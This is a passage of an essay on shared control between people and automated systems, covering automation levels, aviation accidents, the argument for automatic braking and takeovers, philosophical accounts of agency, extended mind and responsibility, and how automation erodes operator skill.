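|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
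| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 6.5 | Announces what it is going to do and acts at once |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) applies the scale to a car whose lane-keeping system detects that the driver has hardly steered for some time. The computer is meant to return the steering to him so that he pays attention. At level 4 it tells him that he seems bored, but a drowsy driver may not notice the message. At level 5 it offers to let him drive, and keeps steering if he does not answer. At level 6 it announces that he will have control in a few seconds,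 and at level 7 that he already has it. At level 8 it hands over silently, and he finds out when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane. A higher level can therefore mean that the machine has more power to make the human drive, rather than that it does more of the driving itself.

One system can have different levels of automation for different functions. An airliner's collision-avoidance system automatically locates nearby aircraft, determines whether one is a threat and selects a climb or descent. It then issues an advisory to the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre themselves. In 2002, two airliners with this system were converging over southern Germany. One crew followed its advisory to descend. The other crew received an advisory to climb but also descended, and the aircraft collided.

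Inagaki treats level 5 as the highest level of automation at which the human keeps final authority. At level 6 the human can still veto the machine's action within a limited time, but the veto is of little use to someone who has not understood the problem by then.

### Two flights and what each partner knew

Taking back control from a machine also requires knowing what it has been doing. *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) gives two examples of this difficulty, a Boeing 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific and an Airbus A330 that crashed on a test flight.

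In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747-SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet when its outermost right engine lost power. This left more thrust on the left side than on the right. According to the *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the autopilot could control roll with surfaces on the wings but could not use the rudder, so it lowered the left wing to compensate.

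The captain knew the engine had failed and was watching the airspeed fall. He turned a control on the autopilot to begin a descent, then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled further to the right and dived into cloud. When the horizon line on his attitude display turned vertical, the crew thought the instruments had failed. The captain could not stabilise the aircraft until it had come out of the cloud and descended to 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

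Inagaki emphasises that the captain had no explicit indication of how much the autopilot was correcting for the failed engine. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. Both explanations can be right. The first officer saw the aircraft banking when he looked up from a radio call, so some of the evidence was available to anyone who checked, but a clearer warning from the autopilot might have led the captain to check sooner.

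In the 1994 accident at Toulouse, Airbus was testing how the A330's autopilot would handle a climb with one engine out. The crew engaged the autopilot six seconds after take-off. Its target altitude was 2,000 feet, which, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, was left over from the previous phase of the flight. While both engines were running and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, the autopilot calculated how to level off smoothly at that height. Two seconds later, the captain reduced the left engine to idle to simulate a failure, and the autopilot switched to the mode for levelling off.

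With one engine, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet per minute, so the autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the climb it had already calculated. That mode had no limit on the nose angle, which reached about 32 degrees. The speed fell to 100 knots, 18 below the minimum at which the crew could control the aircraft. The captain disconnected the autopilot too late to prevent the crash, which killed all seven people on board.

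The crew knew the engine was idle because they had idled it, but the autopilot's calculation did not account for this. The crew had also not noticed that the autopilot had changed mode. The Independent reported that the French inquiry found no equipment failure and that the captain had been slow to react. Australian Aviation (1994) described a busy day of flights and meetings beforehand and a very short briefing while taxiing. It also listed the missing limit on the nose angle as a major factor.

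Both captains had final authority and used it, but too late to prevent the loss of control. Both accidents support showing crews what the automation is doing. Neither shows that the machine should have had more authority, and at Toulouse the autopilot itself raised the nose too far.

Inagaki makes a better argument for automatic action from a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia. The crew of a Boeing 757 had extended the speed brakes, panels that help an aircraft descend, and then strayed into the mountains. When a ground warning sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but he forgot to retract the speed brakes. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract them automatically could have prevented the crash. The pilot had not ordered the retraction, but it would have helped him climb, which he was clearly trying to do.

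### The argument for acting without permission

Many engineers hold that the human must always have final authority over automation, a principle they call human-centred automation. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that safety sometimes requires an exception.

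They begin with a car ahead that brakes sharply while the driver behind does nothing. The computer has to detect the danger and also detect that the driver is not braking. It may then either warn the driver or apply the brakes. If its two kinds of error are independent, the chances of preventing an accident are:

- **With a warning:** P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)
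- **With automatic braking:** P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking)

If the computer detects 95 per cent of dangers and 99 per cent of failures to brake, automatic braking prevents about 94 per cent of these accidents. If drivers respond in time to 70 per cent of warnings, warnings prevent about 66 per cent. Automatic braking can never do worse on this measure, because a warning depends on the same two detections and also on the driver responding in time.

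This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the automatic brakes work whenever the computer applies them. The effects of the computer's mistakes are harder to assess. It will mistake a safe road for a dangerous one equally often whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically, but an unnecessary warning is annoying, while unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end crash. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information. Waiting makes warnings less useful to a greater extent than automatic braking, because a driver warned late has less time to respond.

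They discuss these costs but do not put numbers on them. Suppose that an unneeded intervention costs 1 and a danger that nobody averts costs 100. Suppose also that the machine's action always works and that a false warning costs nothing. The expected costs for each warning are then:

| How often the warning is right | Share of real dangers the driver responds to | Cost of waiting for the driver | Cost of acting |
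|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.90 × 0.30 × 100 = 27 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 |
| 1% | 99.5% | 0.01 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.005 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 |

The machine should act in the first case and leave the decision to the driver in the second. If the driver responds to 70 per cent of dangers, acting does less harm on average whenever more than about 3 per cent of warnings are right. If the driver responds to 99.5 per cent, more than two-thirds of warnings have to be right.

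A good detector can still give mostly false warnings if dangers are rare. Suppose that one traffic situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the computer detects 99 per cent of the dangerous ones but mistakes one safe situation in 1,000 for a danger. Only about 9 per cent of its warnings would be right. If the harms of braking needlessly and of failing to brake are the same as before, the computer should still brake for the less responsive driver but not for the more responsive one.

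It is hard to know how often real drivers fail to respond. Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis studied 359 head-on and rear-end collisions from 1993 to 2001 and found that 37.9 per cent of the drivers had neither braked nor steered to avoid the crash. But the study covered only collisions, which leaves out drivers who braked in time, so the proportion who fail to respond to danger in general is probably much lower.

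### Stopping a driver from acting

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Here the computer has to stop an action rather than supply a missing one. It can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer so that he can still turn it by pushing harder (soft protection), or ignore his steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents because it does not depend on the driver changing his mind. But if the computer is wrong, hard protection stops him from making a safe lane change, whereas soft protection lets him overrule it.

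The computer is also more likely to misread the driver here. It can easily detect when he is braking, but it has to infer an upcoming lane change from signs such as more frequent glances at the side mirror.

In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, which stopped them from changing lanes, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, and drivers who had experienced false alarms might have been less willing to accept automatic braking too.

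### Authority that depends on the moment

Inagaki had earlier made a similar argument about pilots, who are much better trained than most drivers. If an engine fails during take-off, the crew should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and otherwise continue. They may have only a second or two to recognise the failure, decide and begin to stop. The engine alarm may also be false.

Inagaki compared the expected losses from letting a pilot or a computer decide whether to abort a take-off after an alarm. When the alarm comes far below V1, the speed above which a take-off should not be aborted, the pilot should decide, even though he may be slow or mistaken. When it comes almost at V1 and he may hesitate, the computer should decide. Between these points, the better choice depends on the circumstances. In a later simulator experiment that Inagaki describes, some aircraft overran the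 runway when pilots had full authority, even with a display that told them whether to go or abort, but none did when the computer could take over to continue the take-off.

Some combat aircraft have a system that trades authority in this way. It warns the pilot of an approaching collision with the ground. If he does not pull up hard, it takes control and pulls up itself.

Inagaki calls arrangements like this, in which authority can pass in either direction, "coagency". With Sheridan, he adopts Hollnagel and Woods's description of human and machine as "equal" partners. Equality here means that neither is entitled to authority in every situation. They do not always have the same authority, since in the take-off analysis the whole decision sometimes belongs to one of them.

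### Less practice and unclear responsibility

One objection to letting the machine take over is that the person gets less practice and so may become less able to act alone. How serious this is depends on what the machine takes over. A driver whose car brakes automatically once in five years loses very little practice, but if the car keeps its distance from the one ahead every day, she loses almost all her practice at that task.

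Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, reports a related worry among Japanese regulators, who feared that drivers would stop paying attention if automatic emergency brakes prevented collisions altogether. Designers therefore limited the brakes to reducing the damage from a collision. Inagaki thought drivers were unlikely to become inattentive, because they would rarely see the brakes work and would gain only a few seconds by relying on them, at the risk of their lives. A government task force accepted this reasoning in 2011 and decided that the brakes should aim to avoid collisions.

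Frequent help, however, may lead people to rely on it. In an experiment Inagaki describes, 20 students drove a simulated car whose cruise control could not brake hard enough in an emergency. In seven successive trials, an alert sounded when they needed to brake themselves. When the alert failed to sound in the next trial, they responded significantly later. This shows how quickly people can come to rely on an alert, but not that they had lost any skill at braking. Johnson found no study that measured long-term skill retention after adaptive automation. Two studies tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no significant difference and the other found a slight decline.

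If the driver's skill does decline, the cost rule in the invented example would have the same effect as a factory system that gives more help to a weaker worker. The machine would intervene more often as she responded to fewer dangers, so she would get even less practice. The calculation leaves out this loss of practice.

The other objection is that takeovers make it unclear who is responsible. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame a person for an accident just because she had full authority, if she had no time to use it. But if a machine brakes for a danger that does not exist, the driver may be held responsible for something she did not do. Inagaki suggests that people could approve life-saving automatic actions in advance. A driver might agree to emergency braking when she buys the car, and three years later the car might brake for a shadow and be hit from behind. Her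 consent to the braking would not settle whether she, the manufacturer or the driver behind should be held responsible for the crash.

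## Who acts when a human and a machine act together?

When a car brakes by itself for a shadow, the braking could be something the driver did, something the car did, or something that merely happened. The distinction matters because people are usually held responsible for what they do. Engineers can measure how well a driver and a car stay in control without settling this question, but to say that the two act together, they need some account of what an action is and who performs it.

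### The person whose intention causes the action

Many philosophers hold that an action belongs to the agent whose intention brings it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the causal version of this view the "standard theory", and it owes most to Donald Davidson. Roughly, an event is an intentional action if the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way and make it reasonable from her point of view. A woman acts intentionally when she flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch works the lamp. If the light also warns a burglar, she has alerted him without meaning to. For Davidson, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are one event under two descriptions. It is her action because she intended it under the first.

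On this view, people can act through machines. A driver who sets the cruise control to 70 and misses the sign for a lower limit is speeding, even though the car is holding the speed. The car that brakes for a shadow is a harder case. The driver bought the car on purpose, perhaps years earlier, but it would be odd to say that she braked by buying it.

The words "in the right way" are also a problem. Suppose a paralysed man controls a robotic arm through electrodes in his brain. He intends to make the arm drop a cup, but the thought frightens him, and the computer misreads the resulting burst of brain activity and opens the hand. His intention caused what he intended, yet he did not drop the cup. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and it is the most serious problem for the standard theory. Machines make it more pressing because they add steps between the intention and the result.

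### Devices that fill a gap

The man with the robotic arm is using a brain-computer interface, which records signals from the brain and turns them into movements of a device. The standard theory seems to fit such an interface well when it works as it should. In *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* (2014), the philosopher Walter Glannon describes how one may let someone who cannot move her body turn an intention into an action. Injury has cut the link between intention and movement, and the interface restores it. Some legal definitions of an act as a willed bodily movement would exclude what she does, but it is hard to see why moving a cursor by thought should count for less than moving it with a mouse.

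Glannon's argument is harder to make for deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes alter the brain's activity directly. Someone who uses an interface has to imagine and plan each movement, but someone whose electrodes relieve depression doesn't have to make any such effort. One man in a trial in Toronto recovered well enough to return to work, then relapsed when the battery ran down. "I'm just happy it wasn't me, that it was the battery," he said. But if the battery explains his relapse, the device rather than the man seems to deserve the credit for what he did while he was well.

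Glannon (2014) replies that the man blamed the wrong thing for his symptoms. His illness caused them, and the stimulation had been suppressing them. The device supplements his mental capacities without replacing them, so he and the device share control. Similarly, a person who can't read once their glasses break was still the one reading when they wore them.

Glannon also distinguishes agency, the capacity to form and carry out plans, from autonomy. An autonomous person can reflect critically on the mental states that move her and endorse them as her own. This idea draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought people differ from other agents in caring about which of their desires they act on. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often have agency without much autonomy in this sense. They wash their hands repeatedly and feel that the urge is imposed on them. A device that weakened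 the urge would make their behaviour more their own, even though a machine would now partly cause it.

The philosophers who coined "cyberbilities" object that this account makes the device sound too passive. An electrocardiogram detects a heartbeat that would be there anyway, but a brain-computer interface cannot simply read finished intentions from the brain. Its software learns to pick out useful signals from a small, noisy sample, while the user trains for a long time to produce signals the software can use. Ordinary movement draws on the whole central nervous system, which has to reorganise itself to work through the interface. In their view, the device changes how intentions lead to action, as well as bridging a gap.

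The reorganisation of the brain is weak evidence of shared agency by itself, since learning the violin also changes the brain and the violin is not an agent. The software's own contribution is better evidence. Some speech interfaces use a statistical model of language to help work out what a paralysed person is trying to say. If the person means to say "I'm tired" but the signal is unclear, the system might fill the gap with words they did not intend, such as "I'm fine", because those are more common.

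### How much of an action can pass to a machine?

If machines contribute more to some actions than to others, asking only whether they act may be a mistake. The sociologist Werner Rammert (2008) proposed treating agency as a matter of degree. In *Where the action is*, he distinguishes three levels, which he had developed with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. At the level of causality, a person or thing makes a difference, and a bank clerk and a cash machine that hand over the same notes are equal. At the level of contingency, the person or thing could have behaved otherwise and selects among options as circumstances change. The level of intentionality covers reflective action, as well as behaviour that people control or interpret using words such as "belief" and "goal".

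Rammert does not want to call every tool an agent. In his example, a simple mechanical brake is passive, and engineers can still describe it perfectly well in mechanical terms if it has a motor or a feedback mechanism. The brakes on some high-speed trains monitor conditions and start braking by themselves, and the brakes on different wheels may also communicate with each other. He thinks the vocabulary of agency begins to explain something only at about this point.

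Another account of the model divides a single action into three dimensions: effective (the work that changes something in the world), regulative (monitoring and correcting that work) and intentional (setting the goal and planning how to reach it). These dimensions describe parts of an action, whereas Rammert's own levels grade whatever carries it out.

Satellite navigation shows how a machine's contribution can extend across the three dimensions. A driver enters her sister's address, and the device finds the car's position and calculates a route. At this stage its contribution is mainly effective. When traffic builds up, it sends her through a different village, so it also regulates the journey. It chooses the fastest route unless she changes the setting, although she might have preferred the coast road. If it then suggests a restaurant and she decides to stop there, it has influenced her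 goals. She still chose to visit her sister and could have driven past the restaurant, so the device plays only a partial role in the intentional dimension.

Rammert concludes that the unit that acts is the whole "hybrid constellation" of people, machines and programs. The main example is an Airbus taking tourists to Tenerife. The pilot, the most obvious actor, knows the destination and can intervene, but depends on a co-pilot and on controllers. The airline chose the route and the departure time, and for most of the flight the autopilot software corrects the height, speed and direction.

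This describes well how the tourists reach Tenerife, but the conclusion does not quite follow. A long list of necessary contributors shows that the pilot could not have done it alone, but not that the contributors form one agent. A novelist depends on printers too, and that doesn't make the printers joint authors. Rammert offers his scale for describing and classifying activities, and it does that well. It can capture differences that a simple division between users and tools would miss, such as the autopilot doing more on one flight than on another.

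### Hybrid agency and the brain

Hybrid agency often means agency spread over human and technical elements so closely joined that neither alone can take credit for the action. Philosophical work on cyberbilities defines it more narrowly, requiring the technology to connect directly to the brain. Under this definition, a pilot and an autopilot have distributed agency, in Rammert's sense, but not hybrid agency, while a patient and the brain interface that drives her wheelchair have both. The restriction exists because an implant works on the source of a person's actions, while an ordinary tool works only on their results. The distinction is reasonable but not sharp, since a chatbot that someone consults before every decision may shape her intentions more than an electrode in her motor cortex would.

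A cyberbility is an opportunity that hybrid agency creates. The term adapts the "capabilities" of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be. A paralysed woman who can steer her wheelchair with an interface has gained a skill. The cyberbility is the opportunity that skill gives her, such as being able to go to a friend's wedding.

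Autonomy is one of five cyberbilities on a list that its creators call tentative. They doubt that it makes sense to demand that the human part of such a close union always control the machine part. They propose defining autonomy as self-endorsed agency, the extent to which a person experiences her behaviour as something she wills and endorses rather than as coerced or covertly directed. A patient could then be autonomous even if software completed most of a movement, provided she accepted the movement as hers.

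A device may also change what its user endorses. Glannon discusses patients who feel "too good" when stimulation for depression is set too high. A man in this state might wholeheartedly endorse giving away his savings. His experience would pass the test, as would that of someone whose device had steered her too subtly for her to notice. Glannon's version of autonomy works better here because it also requires the ability to reflect critically, which euphoria may impair. An outsider may still have to judge whether that ability is intact.

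### Making the machine part of the mind

Another response draws a wider boundary around the person. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued that some things outside the body are part of their user's mind. They began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the rotation on the screen helps them think.

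If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer does, most people would accept that the implant was part of her thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her skull. Clark and Chalmers concluded that something in the world is part of the cognitive process if it does work that we would call cognitive inside the head, a claim known as the parity principle.

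As Gertler points out, Clark and Chalmers's argument has two parts, and the second is more contentious. It extends belief, as well as processing, beyond the head. In their example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. A woman with a normal memory would have believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

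Clark and Chalmers did not think that everything a person uses becomes part of her mind. One objection to their view is that true cognitive resources are portable, whereas calculators come and go. They replied that reliable coupling is what matters, and that brains also fail at times, for example during sleep. The fuller theory requires that a resource be reliably available, easy to consult, and trusted more or less automatically. Otto's notebook meets these conditions, but a library he visits twice a year does not.

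The best-known objection comes from Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They joke that Clark would say a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. A thing can have a close causal connection with a thinking system without being part of it, so coupling alone does not establish that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Adams and Aizawa call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. They argue that cognitive processes have to be of a certain kind. For instance, they want mental representations to have meaning of their own, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people read it that way. They do not claim that cognition must by definition take place in the brain, a question they find no more interesting than whether our concept of a penguin requires penguins to live in the Antarctic.

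A defender can easily answer the joke. No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but neurons are parts of a system that does. The parity argument also rests on what the notebook does for Otto as well as on its connection to him. Clark defends the comparison further with an imagined Martian whose memory stores pictures of pages. If we would count the Martian's stored pictures as part of its mind, it is hard to exclude Otto's pages merely because they are paper.

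The parity principle can also be reversed. Someone who thinks that rotating a shape on a screen is not thinking could say that the same mechanism would not be thinking inside the skull either. Choosing between this version and Clark and Chalmers's already requires a view about whether minds can extend. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for extended minds commits a fallacy, but they add that a coupled system thinks as a whole only if it works with meanings and, as a whole, takes responsibility for them. When Otto discovers that the museum has moved, he crosses out the old address because he cares whether it is right. It is still open to argument whether this makes Otto and his notebook a responsible whole or only makes Otto a responsible owner.

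Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that AI should be modelled as a component of the user's own cognition, because it now shapes what people notice and which options they consider. If so, making AI safe partly means designing how the person and the system regulate each other. They present this as a position and acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework.

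One measure that Gutoreva and colleagues suggest is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's, which is how much one can learn about one set of decisions from the other. Suppose the AI recommends approving half of a pile of loan applications. If the loan officer's decisions are unrelated to its advice, the mutual information is zero. If she copies every recommendation, or always does the opposite, it reaches its maximum of one bit per decision. A high score therefore cannot distinguish a close partnership from the unthinking deference they want to prevent. They also propose measuring how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, which would help but would not show whether the departures were sensible.

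### Does the machine need intentions?

The answer depends on what "acting together" requires. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, each intends to do a part and relies on the other's intention to do the rest. If joint action always requires this, a machine must have intentions to take part, but it needs none if two things only have to contribute to an outcome that one of them intends. Hollnagel and Woods's coagency doesn't require intentions from both, since it covers a woman with scissors. Glannon's shared control also requires intentions only from the patient, and Otto's notebook contributes to his actions without having any intentions.

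Some accounts go on to treat the contributors as equals. *Material Agency* sets out a parity argument for action, which it links to the sociologist Bruno Latour. According to this argument, if a person and a technology are so coordinated that together they constitute an activity, their contributions do not differ in principle. But although the cut depends on both the woman and the scissors, their contributions do differ in principle, because only the woman could have decided not to cut the paper.

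A program that makes and revises plans is a harder case than scissors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and goals to something if doing so successfully predicts its behaviour. By that standard, a chess program wants to win. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that really represent the goal. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs and goals, a requirement that excluded the machines of his day more clearly than it excludes today's language models. The standard theory can also allow for simpler kinds of agency that involve no representations, so a machine that does not act intentionally may still have some kind of agency.

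Gutoreva and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by studying how the combination affects people's thinking and behaviour, which they can reasonably do without deciding whether AI has goals of its own. They also consider the objection that real coordination needs shared intentions and adaptation on both sides, and answer that people often coordinate well while contributing unequally. But unequal partners, such as a surgeon and a trainee, still both have intentions, so their success does not show that coordination is possible when one partner has none.

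The human in a pair doesn't always act from considered intentions either. Rammert, citing the sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann, says that only five per cent of people's activities involve reflected intentions. The figure would be hard to test, and it is weaker evidence against the standard theory than it may seem, because a driver who changes gear without thinking still does so for a reason. Compulsive behaviour is a better example, and Kropp and Renner (2026) use a case involving it in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* to argue that people and machines can both behave automatically.

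Their case condenses observations from research on children's therapy into the story of a boy they call Noah. Noah learns to wash his hands carefully early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Over the next few years the precaution becomes a compulsion, and by the time he gets treatment his hands are inflamed and his family has reorganised the household around his rules. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and how well his skin conducts electricity. When it detects rising stress, it gently signals him to use the mental techniques he has learned.

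Before he gets the wristband, Noah washes because he feels he must. If the wristband works, its signal gives him a chance to stop and choose, so a programmed device helps to make his behaviour intentional. Kropp and Renner describe "co-agency" among Noah, the wristband and his therapists. They go too far, though, when they suggest that machines are more purposive than most human behaviour because machines follow if-then rules. Following such a rule doesn't require a purpose, since even a doorbell does it. The case supports the more modest claim that a device without intentions can affect whether a person acts on his own.

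### Acting, being conscious and having moral status

Even if a human and a machine act as one agent, the pair may not be conscious. A company can sign a contract, for example, but few people think companies are conscious. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's beliefs extend into his notebook, but allowed that his experiences may depend only on what happens inside him. Much of what the brain does is unconscious but still cognitive, so a process outside the head could also be cognitive without anyone being aware of it.

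Moral status is a separate matter. Something has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Burning Otto's notebook may wrong him much more than burning another man's diary would wrong that man, especially if the notebook held some of Otto's beliefs. But the wrong is done to Otto, and the argument gives the notebook no claims of its own. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, similarly treats language models as parts of extended human agency, and concludes that people should govern them as such rather than as autonomous moral subjects. This does not rule out moral status for every AI system, but anyone who thinks a system has it needs an argument that doesn't rest on the system's having helped a person to act, perhaps one about whether it can suffer.

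### Who answers for what they do?

The simplest answer is the standard view that whoever intended an action is responsible for it. Glannon extends this to some later behaviour that the person no longer controls. Suppose a patient with a clear mind turns up the voltage of his stimulator to lift his mood, becomes euphoric, and behaves recklessly. Glannon holds him responsible if he could have foreseen that this would probably happen, even though he did not intend to be reckless. The principle does not cover every case, because a driver who consented to automatic braking in advance could hardly foresee that it would probably stop the car needlessly on a particular afternoon.

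Some ethicists worry that brain-computer interfaces create a "responsibility gap". If a patient's robotic arm knocks over a kettle and scalds a nurse, the patient may have meant only to reach for a cup, and the engineers did not choose the movement and could not have predicted it. An observer may be unable to tell whether the error began in the signal or in the software.

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, then a wrong address in it is his own mistaken belief. By the same reasoning, an AI system's errors would be its user's errors, even though the company that built it may be the only party able to correct them. A company that updated the system would also be altering its customers' minds. Noller discusses critics who think theories of extended cognition are too optimistic about such relationships. One of them, Haraldsen, argues that many digital products serve a company's interests,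 which may conflict with the user's. No company controls Otto's notebook. Gutoreva and colleagues recognise that it can become hard to tell who is responsible when people delegate their judgement to an opaque system, and they ask designers to show where information comes from and how uncertain it is. This would help users check an answer, but it would not settle who is responsible if the answer is wrong.

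Kropp and Renner centre their account on responsibility, which they distinguish from accountability. Responsibility concerns what someone ought to do in future, while accountability means having to justify what has already happened. They hold that neither belongs to a single person or device in a network like Noah's. The therapists depend on technicians, sensors and parents, and understand only part of how the wristband works. Kropp and Renner think the characteristic danger of this arrangement is that each participant assumes somebody else will take responsibility and nobody does.

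But their own analysis suggests that responsibility can be divided fairly precisely. They observe that people authorise the use of AI and that AI never authorises itself. Suppose the makers calibrated the wristband on adults, so it stays silent while Noah scrubs his hands raw. The makers should answer for the calibration, and the researchers for giving the wristband to a child when they knew that comparative data for children were limited. A therapist who saw his hands and trusted the readings anyway would also be partly responsible, but Noah would not. Blame is often shared like this in accidents that involve no computers.

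This division of responsibility works only if the people involved can carry out their share. A therapist cannot reasonably be held responsible for failing to overrule the wristband if she cannot judge Noah's condition without it. Kropp and Renner's guidelines therefore require therapists to be able to assess a patient with and without the sensor data, and users to remain able to make their own decisions. Kropp and Renner compare this to pilots who practise landing in a simulator with the autopilot off. They also want the wristband to help Noah until he no longer needs it, and worry that if it does too much, he may learn little about recognising his own stress.

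## How can working with a machine wear down a person's skill?

A worker who hands part of a job to a machine usually gets less practice at that part, and skills weaken without practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, is the classic account of this problem. Researchers have also proposed other mechanisms, some of which can make a person perform badly alone without having lost any skill.

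### Bainbridge's ironies

In the plants Bainbridge described, an automatic system runs the process and an operator takes over if something goes wrong. Suppose the operator has to raise the temperature in a tank. An experienced operator makes only a few adjustments, and the temperature rises smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and then overcorrects, so the temperature swings above and below the target. The experienced operator knows how much to adjust and when, and Bainbridge thought this part of the skill was especially likely to deteriorate without use.

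After years of watching the automation, a former expert may therefore control the plant like a beginner. If he takes over and the temperature starts to swing, he has to work out whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his corrections. He also has to undo his bad adjustments, which adds to his work. He is taking over when something has already gone wrong, so the job needs someone more skilled and less busy than usual.

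Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use, including the understanding of the plant they need to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge compared this to a school subject that someone hasn't thought about since passing the exam. Written procedures help only partly because they cannot cover every fault. She found it ironic that operators are taught to follow instructions and then have to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. Hollnagel and Dekker extend this criticism to human factors engineering in general, which they think treats people's variability as a liability even though procedures and automation depend on it.

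If Bainbridge was right, operators should get worse at working unaided as automation becomes more reliable, and they should do worst on rare, difficult faults. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. More reliable automation can still make a plant safer. If failures become ten times rarer and operators become twice as likely to mishandle each one, the plant will have a fifth as many mishandled failures.

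Some operators seem to have resisted the loss of practice. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. She thought people valued their skill partly because having it meant they knew they could take over if they had to.

### Learning the display instead of the process

Hollnagel and Woods distinguish amplifiers, such as the stethoscope, from interpreters, such as a screen that displays "abnormal rhythm". The distinction concerns what people practise rather than how much. According to Bade, they drew on the philosopher Don Ihde and called a person's relation to an amplifier an "embodiment relation" and the relation to an interpreter a "hermeneutic", or interpretive, relation.

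An operator who works through an interpreter all day may get practice only at reading its display. She would probably do well as long as the display worked and looked familiar, but badly if it failed or the plant did something its designers had not foreseen. Researchers could test this by giving her the same plant with a different display. She should adapt fairly quickly if she understood the process, but might not know what to do if she had learned only the old display.

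Bainbridge had a similar worry about displays that are too clear. Memory research suggested that people remember information better when they have to think about its meaning, so an operator with a very clear display might learn little about how the plant works. She offered this as speculation, and pointed out that a clear display always helps people react quickly.

Amplifiers and interpreters differ in degree. Reactor operators can't sense the pressure inside a reactor directly, so they all rely on instruments. But an operator who sees the pressure rising on a gauge still has to work out why, whereas a message that reads "valve 3 stuck" gives her the cause.

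### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to something outside the head, for example by writing a shopping list. It usually improves performance at the time, but people may remember less afterwards. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 people copy patterns, either by memorising parts of them or by repeatedly looking back. When looking back was made harder, people did so less often and copied less well, but they remembered more in a surprise test. A second experiment with 172 people confirmed these results. The experiments show that people learned less about the patterns they offloaded, not that their memory got worse in general.

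An aid can also change the method people use. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people planned short routes on a map. People with a pen could mark the places and then more or less see a good route. People without one had to plan one stretch at a time and hold it in memory. On difficult maps, those who planned well with the pen tended to be good at visual search, while those who planned well without it tended to have good spatial working memory. Someone could therefore plan many routes with a pen and get little practice at the method they would need without it.

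People also tend to offload more than they need to, especially if they have been able to do so before. Even so, Florean and colleagues call concerns about long-term harm mainly speculative.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found mixed evidence on whether using technology weakens people's skills. In one study, people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. But meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving. Another meta-analysis, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found less cognitive impairment among those who used technology, though this may partly be because cognitively healthy people find technology easier to use. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI might be more harmful than earlier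 tools because it can compose a whole argument as well as store facts or do sums.

### Losing touch without losing skill
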